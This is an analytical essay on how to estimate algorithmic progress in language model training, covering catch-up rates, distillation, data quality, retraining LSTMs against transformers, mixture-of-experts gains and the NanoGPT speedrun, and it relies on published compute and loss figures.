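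The 2.7x is probably too low, because a fit that ignores dates counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the last method least and put it in an appendix. Scher correctly objects that it uses more models than their main estimate does, but each of its lines is still based on a handful.

### Absurd rates from short intervals

If two models reach the same level t years apart, and the later one needs r times less computation, the implied yearly rate is

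$$m = r^{1/t}.$$

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly but used around a fifth of the training computation. If training computation kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning about their own method, because the fivefold drop overstates the discoveries made in that month. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had chosen to put its effort into post-training (the stages after pretraining) on a smaller model.

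Errors in the data grow in the same way. Outsiders have to estimate the computation behind most commercial models. If one estimate is off by a factor of 2, the annual rate calculated from two models released a year apart is also off by a factor of 2, but the error grows to a factor of 4,096 if the models were released a month apart.

Scher's lines have this problem at several capability levels. At a score of 50, a line through two models gave a rate of 2x per year. When he included less certain compute estimates, which added Grok 4 to the line, the rate rose to 2.65 × 10^16x per year. At a score of 10, the rate ranged from 1.15x to 10 million x per year depending on which model he left out. Using the median sensibly limits the effect of such outliers, but it doesn't help if most of the lines are too steep.

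The method keeps only the model that used the least computation so far, so it tends to include models whose computation has been underestimated and drop those whose computation has been overestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200x per year because of wrong figures for a couple of models, which he later corrected.

### The first model as a weak baseline

The baseline for each line is the first model to reach that capability level. If that model used w times as much computation as good practice at the time required, the total fall is overstated by a factor of w, and the yearly rate over T years by a factor of w^(1/T). With w = 5, the yearly rate is 2.2 times too high over two years and 5 times too high over one. Over the eight and a half months that Scher's line for a score of 30 covers, it is nearly 10 times too high.

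Grok 3 was the first model in his data to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later using an estimated tenth of the computation. xAI had presumably made up for less efficient methods with more hardware, so most of that week's apparent progress came from a weak baseline.

Gaps in the data can have the same effect. GPT-4 scored 21.5, yet it is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier and weaker models lack either a score or a computation estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 but has no usable computation estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a model that scored far higher than 5 and probably used far more computation than that score required.

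Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the capabilities-index paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. Shah then withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overestimates catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly train for benchmarks, but he agreed that 3x is too low.

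Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. In September 2025, the model that used the least compute to score at least 65 was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least compute needed would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20x fall, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13x fall. Scher's 80% interval runs from a 2x fall to a 200x fall, so almost any plausible outcome would be consistent with it.

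### Catch-up progress and the frontier

Progress at the frontier is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best capability that anyone can reach with a given amount of computation. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how an old method would have performed with far more computation than anyone gave it. Frontier progress can be faster or slower than catch-up progress. Followers can catch up faster because they know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. But if returns to extra computation shrink rapidly at the frontier, an algorithmic improvement there may raise capability as much as multiplying computation by a very large factor.

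A newer dataset shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The dataset covers October 2022 to March 2025 and excludes reasoning models. The researchers used a regression to separate the effects of computation, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and factors specific to each model. The yearly rates below are rough conversions from their totals.

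| What fell | Total fall in computation | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for a given score, progress shared by all developers | 7.5x | 3.5x |
| Cheapest model scoring 15%, major developers | 50x | 6x |
| Cheapest model scoring 15%, including small developers | About 8,000x | 60x |

The same data can thus support either 3.5x or 60x. The 3.5x figure is uncertain because no shared gain appeared after the first half of 2024.

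Differences in efficiency between individual models explain much of the gap. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The model that reaches a given capability level with the least computation comes from the efficient end of that range. As more developers release models, that minimum keeps falling even if typical efficiency stays the same, because more releases mean more chances of an unusually efficient model.

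At the frontier, by contrast, computation grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and in the regression that growth accounts for the entire improvement in score. Shared progress and OpenAI's own advantage also helped, but GPT-4.5 appeared unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, which cancelled out their effect. The apparent inefficiency could be a measurement error, because the computation figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and an overestimate would make the model look inefficient.

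A regulator who worries about dangerous capabilities spreading to small developers needs the catch-up rate, but that rate is the wrong one for forecasting when someone will first reach a new capability.

### Distillation and the teacher's computation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of its training computation. Someone starting without BERT would have to train it first and would use 103% of that computation in total, so the apparent gain of over 30x depends on already having the teacher.

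In Mertens and colleagues' data, the 50x fall in training compute among major developers runs from Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original model into what remained. It had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual 6ND rule. If that training is included, Minitron 4B took more than five times as much compute as Flan-UL2.

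Scher deliberately keeps distilled models in his data because real followers will use whatever teachers exist. This is right for catch-up progress as long as followers can access a teacher. It doesn't apply at the frontier, where a developer can distil its best model into one that needs less compute but can't surpass it that way. Synthetic data, which are training examples that another model wrote, likewise leave that model's computation out of the count.

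It is unclear how much of the measured rate comes from distillation. When Ho, Denain and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their main estimate fell from 6x to 5x. This small change is weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because developers often don't disclose it, and some models in the "undistilled" set may have been distilled too.

### Post-training and reasoning models

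Most of the compute figures cover only pretraining. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% for the great majority of his models, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. As developers use more compute for post-training, figures that omit it will understate the compute needed to train new models.

Reasoning models add a further complication because they also use more computation each time they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. From it they estimated that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9x over GPT-4o on a set of graduate-level science questions.

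A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar central figure of 10x, with results from 1x to 100x. This figure depends on the assumption that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training. The training and longer thinking each contributed roughly 3x, or about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times as long. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

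A one-time gain of 10x can dominate a short trend. Scher's line for a score of 30 covers eight and a half months. A 10x gain within that period would by itself produce a rate of 25x per year, more than the 17x he measured. Extending that rate into later years would assume another invention of the same size about every eight and a half months.

The price of running a benchmark offers a partial check because it includes the cost of the longer answers. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5x to 10x per year. They then restricted the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a fall of about 3x per year, which they attributed to algorithmic progress. Running costs and training costs can change independently, but Scher accepts the lower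 figure as a small reason to doubt rates of 20x to 60x.

### Whether most of the progress is in the data

None of these methods separates better algorithms from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data account for most of the gains of recent years. Llama 2's training data were mainly loosely filtered web pages. He says Qwen3 has a nearly identical architecture, but its developers trained it on a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also notes that companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Two of these companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which, as far as he can tell, came mostly from AI developers.

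Millidge acknowledges that he offers little detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 comparison changes the amount of data as well as its quality. He proposes a better test, training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same amount of computation.

Researchers have since run a similar experiment, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models by combining public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12.0x gain and better recipes gave a 3.7x gain.

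Those two gains multiply to 44x, but the measured rate for both changes together, 1.57x per year, compounds to only about 15x over six years. The split therefore depends on which change is made first. If the data change first, they contribute 12x and the recipes add about 1.25x, but if the recipes change first, they contribute 3.7x and the data add about 4x. On a logarithmic scale, data account for roughly half to nine-tenths of the total.

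This is good support for Millidge at small scale. The researchers tuned the learning rates for most of the older recipes, so the old methods were not obviously weak baselines. However, they warn that their limited tuning leaves more uncertainty than the error bars show. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which can train on poor text without much harm, and that many recipe improvements help only at larger scales. They did not test synthetic or expert-written data, which are central to Millidge's argument.

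The main opposing evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which changes to algorithms explain most of the long-run trend in loss. The two results are compatible because training data that resemble exam questions improve benchmark scores a lot but improve loss on a fixed text only a little. In a small example from the 2026 experiment, models trained on the Pile, a diverse 2020 collection with legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse on the benchmarks than models trained on the 2019 web pages.

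Whether such gains are illusory depends on how well they carry over to other tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's capability separately from recent benchmarks that leading developers report and recent benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. The difference was not statistically significant, and it equals only two or three months of progress at the frontier. But with their value of k, 0.12 units is equivalent to a doubling of training computation, so if developers gained that advantage within a single year, correcting for it would reduce that year's estimate from 6x to about 3x.

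## Retraining old algorithms to measure the total gain

Researchers who estimate progress from published models can't control how much computation each algorithm got, because the developers had already decided it. Whitfill identified this weakness, and Gundlach and colleagues avoided it by training old and new designs themselves. They wanted to know how much of the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their fitted trend could be traced to known changes. In small models, they could account for less than 100x. When they extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the total rose to 3,360x, mostly because of two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation.

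These totals come from the November 2026 version. The total in the first version, from November 2025, was 6,930x, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026 still has that figure.

### One component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer, trained it on web pages, and replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent. The extra computation that the altered model needed to reach the same loss gave the newer part's compute-equivalent gain. These are the main parts they tested:

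| Component | What it does | Modern version | Older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the signals inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU |
| Normalization | Rescales the signals between layers | RMSNorm, before each block | Layer norm, after each block |
| Position encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | Rotary | Sinusoidal |
| Learning-rate schedule | Lowers the learning rate during training | Cosine decay | Inverse square root decay |
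| Optimizer | Turns errors into parameter changes | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) |

They also built two complete older systems. The first, the "Retro Transformer", reverts the first four rows of the table together, which makes it similar to the original 2017 transformer. The second is an LSTM of a kind available in 2012, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read.

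Most individual changes gave gains of less than 2x. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, and the newer normalization gave some of the largest gains. All the changes together gave a 7.9x gain over the LSTM, less than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the individual gains.

The shortfall is even clearer within the transformer family. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that, in the first version's data, the separate gains from the changes between the Retro Transformer and the modern one multiply to 3.5x, but the changes together gave 1.3x. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests that each transformer was a package of parts that worked well together, so reverting a single part produces a hybrid that nobody would have chosen to train. An ablation can therefore produce a weak baseline, and multiplying the gains from several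 ablations counts the damage from each mismatch as progress.

Gundlach and colleagues used other people's estimates for the gains they did not test themselves: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x they measured gives about 76x, which is still nearly 300 times too small to explain 22,000x.

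### Why the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens

The researchers then checked whether the gains change with scale. They trained each design at eight widths, which gave transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million. For each design, they found the lowest loss any of its models reached at each amount of computation, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a curve to the results from 10^16 FLOP upward.

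The part of the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Doubling the computation therefore removes about 4.5% of it for the LSTM and 6% for the transformer. To find the compute-equivalent gain f, we ask how much computation the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with computation C:

$$a\,(fC)^{-0.067} = b\,C^{-0.093} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C) = k\,C^{\,0.093/0.067-1} \approx k\,C^{0.39}$$

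The constants a and b describe how good each design is at a given scale, and k combines them. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

In the first version's data, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. According to Forethought's summary, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP, 28 times at about 10^17, and, by extrapolation, 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. But the Retro Transformer scaled almost exactly like the modern one, and replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the scaling exponent. These improvements therefore behave like the fixed multipliers that most estimates assume.

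The experiments measure the difference in exponents but don't explain it. A plausible reason is that an LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back directly at each earlier token, so the transformer may benefit more from extra capacity and text. The passages in these experiments were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer little opportunity to use this advantage.

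*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) had earlier found the same pattern in speech recognition, with slopes of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as models grew. This supports the idea that the gap widens with scale, although the slopes are closer together than those for text.

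### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent change is the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing a computing budget C between model size N and training text D. The old rule made N proportional to C^0.73 and D to C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the budget would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who called their model Chinchilla, concluded that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase roughly 3.2 times with the same tenfold budget.

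To calculate what the old rule cost, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct. They worked out the loss under Kaplan's division of the budget, then the smallest budget that could reach the same loss. Their formula gives these savings:

| Training computation under the old rule | Saving from the Chinchilla division |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6x |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0x |
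| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7x |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18x |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP and then diverge, because the effect of an error in an exponent grows with the budget. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the old rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter. The error was therefore hard to notice in the smaller experiments that produced the rule, and correcting it became valuable only as training runs grew.

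### From under 100x to 3,360x

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the size of the largest training runs in 2023. In the latest version of the paper, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That is about 1,270x from those two changes and 2.6x from everything else. If the Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7x, the switch to transformers contributes roughly 340x.

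| | First version (November 2025) | Latest version (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested changes together, at small scale | 6.28x | 7.9x |
| With literature estimates added | 60x | About 76x |
| Extrapolated total for 2023 | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Logarithmic share of the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
| Factor missing from 22,000x | 3.2x | 6.5x |

The estimated total halved between versions, but the share due to the two changes barely changed, so the conclusion about where the gains come from is more stable than the total. Gundlach and colleagues also varied their assumptions and got totals from 485x to 35,860x, a range that includes the 22,000x they set out to explain.

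Spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, a gain of 3,360x is about 2.1x per year. The 3,360x total can't be compared directly with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues calculated, because theirs covers only nine years. More importantly, a steady yearly rate describes this history badly, since so much of the gain comes from one switch in 2017 and a correction in 2022.

### The same models against two references

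When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm, the fixed older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, every year on a steadily growing budget. The developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% per year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. The second rate is zero because the study assumes that a mixture of experts gives a constant 2x gain over dense transformers.

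With the exponents above, 63% corresponds to a budget that grows about 3.5-fold per year. The table shows four years for a developer whose budget grows at that rate, with an invented starting point of 200x.

| Year | Training computation | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 200x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 330x | 2x |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 530x | 2x |
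| 3 | 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 870x | 2x |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,400x | 2x |

Nobody discovered anything during these four years. The growth against LSTMs would have been about 75% if the budget had grown 4.2-fold per year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, and zero if the budget had stayed constant.

The gain over the LSTM in the last row is still real, because matching that model with an LSTM would take 1,400 times as much computation. But it would be a mistake to read the growth from 200x to 1,400x as a series of new discoveries that will continue regardless of computing budgets. A gain that comes only from a weak baseline is illusory at any scale, because a developer could have gotten the same result by tuning the old method. Retuning the baseline doesn't remove gains that depend on scale, so measuring how much of a trend comes from larger budgets requires holding the computation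 fixed or changing the reference.

Byrnes applies this to Ho and colleagues' trend. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018's scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025's, and nobody improved any algorithm in between. An estimate based on a constant gain from each algorithm would include an extra 10x gain in efficiency over those seven years, or 39% per year.

A commenter on his post objected that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, the fit should in principle find no progress after 2018. The objection is fair, but the fit uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. If those exponents are too low for transformers, the fit will underestimate the benefit of making them larger. Since later transformers were usually larger, it will attribute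 some of that benefit to their dates. It is hard to tell how much from the published fit. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho gives the scale-dependence explanation considerable weight, though he doesn't think it settles the matter.

Holding the computation fixed removes the growth that comes from larger budgets. Gundlach's interpolated gain of 155x at 10^18 FLOP gives a halving time of about 18 months if spread over 2012 to 2023, as he does, while Forethought spreads it over 2017 to 2025 and gets about 13. The difference arises because most of the 155x comes from the single switch to transformers, so the rate depends on where the period starts and ends. (The first version also gives a figure of only 20x at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26x it measured for the transformer with far less computation.)

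Retraining experiments that start after the switch show much slower progress from algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that newer model recipes improved efficiency by 1.24x per year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP.

If this account is right, small developers have gained far less from new algorithms than large ones. Forethought argues that a cap on training computation would also hold back some algorithmic progress, which would reduce the need to restrict research. Restricting research while budgets keep growing would work poorly, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as training runs grow. For example, by 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

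### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for a training run more than 100,000 times as large. Extrapolating that far can turn small errors in the exponents into large errors in the estimate. The table shows how much the transformer's lead would grow between 10^17 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP under different exponents.

| Exponents | Growth in the gain per tenfold computation | Growth from 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
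|---|---|---|
| 0.067 and 0.093, as measured | 2.4x | 96x |
| 0.072 and 0.093 (a slightly better LSTM) | 2.0x | 31x |
| In the same ratio as for speech recognition | 1.5x | 8x |
| Equal | 1x | 1x |

An error of 0.005 in the LSTM's exponent would change the total by a factor of three. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that the exponents could themselves change with scale. He doesn't blame the researchers, who had little computing power and ran everything on eight graphics chips of a type released in 2017.

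We can partly check the extrapolation at an intermediate scale. If the first version's gain of 28x at about 10^17 FLOP kept growing at the measured pace, it would be well over 100x at 10^19. In a 2025 preprint cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues estimated that the switch gives a gain of 20x to 50x at around that scale. Their estimate is also rough, so it doesn't refute the curve, but it suggests that the curve may be too steep even over the first two of the five orders of magnitude.

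Sanderson's team does agree that scale matters. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of the team reports that the largest advances in their literature review needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Whether the LSTM was tuned well enough

The total gain measured in this study depends on how good the LSTM baseline was. Gundlach and colleagues gave each design the same number of learning-rate trials, which makes the comparison fairer than in many papers on new methods. But this doesn't make up for years of unequal effort before the study. The transformer's other settings draw on a large recent literature about training transformers at scale, while most of the LSTM's came from Melis and colleagues' 2017 experiments, which used much smaller datasets.

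One of the settings inherited from Melis and colleagues was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset. On the larger web dataset, removing dropout lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 also holds at such high losses, this change helped as much as using about 8x more computation, about the same as the entire small-scale gain of 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues caught the problem, but they would have needed a much wider search to rule out others like it.

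The LSTM had only one layer. One layer beat two at the smallest and largest sizes tested, but that is weak evidence about an LSTM thousands of times as large. If deeper LSTMs scale better, the one-layer curve is too flat and the extrapolated gap is too wide. Training also traced the LSTM's errors back through at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 in a passage. A longer window might have helped the LSTM.

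The exponents for both the LSTM and the modern transformer may also be off because the researchers took their best losses from whole training curves, including points partway through a run, before the learning rate had finished falling. A run planned to end at that point would probably have reached a lower loss. Both designs used the same schedule, so much of this error should cancel, but it adds uncertainty to exponents that are already close together.

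Other work supports the transformer's exponent better than the LSTM's. A 2024 replication by Porian and colleagues found values from 0.092 to 0.106, close to the 0.093 measured here. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so the LSTM curve, the more doubtful of the two, has also been checked less. They acknowledge that an extensive search could change even the scaling relationship. They cite a 2025 paper by Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto that found only a very small gap between SGD and Adam once SGD had the right settings. Adam's gain, one of the largest in the ablations, may therefore also be partly illusory.

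Redesigned recurrent networks can apparently scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than a transformer with the same training computation. The xLSTM's own developers wrote the paper, so its result needs the same retesting as any other claimed gain. Even if the result is confirmed, the xLSTM would be an unfair baseline for 2012, because its new components are themselves algorithmic progress. The right test is to train a 2012 LSTM with the best settings anyone can find, and nobody has done that at a scale near 10^22 FLOP.

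### What the experiments leave out

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not measure the gain from better data and relied on an estimate from the literature. That estimate, 3x, describes the spread between common web datasets. DCLM's developers claim 10x for their newer dataset. Using 10x would raise the small-scale total from about 76x to about 250x, still far below 22,000x.

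The benefit of better data could instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when computation is limited, but that its advantage shrinks as computation grows, until it is better not to filter. A 3x gain measured with small models may therefore overstate the gain for large ones.

The 1.6x estimate for tokenizers has the opposite problem. Byrnes traces it to a comparison with a tokenizer built from English text alone but used on several languages, which no sensible developer would do. In one comparison he cites, a recent tokenizer compressed text only 0 to 15% better than GPT-2's. If he is right, most of the estimated gain comes from another weak baseline.

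Commenters on Byrnes's post listed many newer techniques that the experiments leave out, such as Muon and more efficient forms of attention. One of the study's authors replied that they know of these and consider them important, but that the study stops at the first half of 2023 to match Ho and colleagues' data. That cutoff is reasonable, but it means the results can't be used to estimate progress since then. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have added perhaps 10x since 2018.

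The retraining experiments also leave out post-training. Forethought expects the gain from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the main technique behind reasoning models, to depend on scale. A model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off much earlier than large ones. But Forethought admits that nobody has measured how the gain changes with computation. Ho notes in his review for Epoch AI that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

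A count of FLOP also misses some useful changes. Some of the changes with tiny measured gains, including RMSNorm (as distinct from normalizing before each block) and newer learning-rate schedules, make training more stable. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that the main value of many model improvements was to make large training runs possible. That benefit doesn't show up in tests on a small model that trains without trouble with or without them.

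### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them on each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from this design as a constant 2x, but newer research suggests that it is larger and grows with computation.

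The best evidence comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models. They found that the gain over a dense model follows a power law in the training budget and grows as the share of active experts falls. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts on each token, they predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP.

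The researchers then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion at a time, while the dense model had 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, with about a seventh of the computation. The researchers had also searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes for each type separately, so the dense baseline was probably not badly weakened. However, this was a single comparison at one scale, and the claim that the gain keeps growing depends on the fitted law.

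Other studies disagree about the size and direction of the effect. Forethought cites an older estimate of 20x at only 10^20 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with 7x at a hundred times that compute. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes work from 2022 that found the benefit shrinking as models grew. That work used fixed datasets, so the larger models may have had too little text to make use of their experts. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents. The gain would then be the same at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

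The gain from current designs seems more likely to grow with scale than to stay at 2x, because Tian and colleagues tested those designs directly over a range of budgets. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the latest total from 3,360x to about 11,800x, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of the new total on a logarithmic scale. But designs with many small experts became prominent only in 2024, so most of that increase falls after the study's period.

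A growing gain would also change the reference-algorithm example. The developer who trains the same kind of model on a growing budget would show some yearly progress against dense transformers as well, again without discovering anything. The measured rate of progress would be zero only if the reference were another mixture-of-experts model of the same design.

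## Reading public training speed contests

Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM was only as good as one small team could make it. In a public speed contest, dozens of people tune the same training code, and each has an incentive to find improvements the others missed. The best documented contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, which has run since May 2024. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest run on eight Nvidia H100 chips holds the record.

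Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, chose the target loss of 3.28 to match a GPT-2 replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. That replication took 45 minutes and counts as the first entry. The rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) let contestants change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the streams of training and test text. Because the loss varies between runs, contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss is no higher than 3.28 (p < 0.01).

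### A baseline that rivals have tuned

Each new record has to beat the last one, so contestants can't choose a weak baseline. They usually start from the record holder's code and settings, so the individual speedups multiply to give the total speedup. Anyone can check that total by running the first and latest versions on the same machine. In retrieval research, reported gains failed for years to add up to a matching overall gain.

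The contest also corrects for differences between machines. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, gives an example from 2026. The official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contestant who reran the record-holding version got 86.74. The new version took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official time and logged 85.58.

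The first entry is the exception, because Karpathy was trying to replicate a 2019 model rather than set a speed record. Jordan's first improvement tuned the learning rate and added rotary position encoding, which cut the time to 31.4 minutes. Part of that 1.43x gain came from correcting an under-tuned baseline, the same problem that made AdamW look weak in the optimizer papers.

After dozens of records, the bias may even favor the old method. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes and set a record with one. New learning-rate schedules brought no gain, apparently because the students compared them, untuned, with a schedule that others had tuned by hand. A new method can therefore lose in the contest even if it would win after equal tuning.

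### Where the 31x came from

In April 2026, METR used an AI system to classify the first 77 records, from 36 contributors. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31x speedup. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, ideas they adapted with significant changes 3.0x, and ideas they invented 1.6x. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the speedup and invented ideas for about 14%.

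Many imports took little effort. In November 2024, for example, a contestant switched to FlexAttention, newly released software for calculating attention, and the training time fell by 30%. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

The contest's own rate, about 6.5x per year, is therefore high mainly because it started behind known practice. The pace fell sharply once contestants had caught up:

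| Period | Record time | Speedup | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 15x | About 70x |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 minutes | 2.1x | About 1.9x |
| Whole period | 45 to 1.43 minutes | 31x | About 6.5x |

(The record rose from 2.99 to 3.00 minutes because of a faster entry in between and a change in the timing rules.)

### The same gain over seven years

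Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency at this scale has improved by 1.61x per year since 2019. This looks like a different finding from 6.5x, but it describes nearly the same gain. He calculates that all but about 1.1x of the contest's speedup came from using fewer FLOP, which leaves a gain of roughly 28x. Spread over the 22 months of the contest, 28x is about 6x per year. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, it is

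$$28^{1/7} \approx 1.61.$$

The longer period is the right one for estimating algorithmic progress because the contestants spent their first months collecting improvements that other researchers had made since 2019.

The factor of 1.1x for everything except FLOP seems low, given that *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 9 of the 28 seconds saved in one stretch of 2025 to engineering, such as faster data loading. But 1.1x is a net figure, and some changes that save FLOP also use the chips less efficiently. Jordan's figures support 1.1x for the early records. By February 2025 the model needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 13.7-fold fall that nearly matches the 15-fold fall in time. Even if the true factor were 2x, the yearly rate would only drop to about 1.5x.

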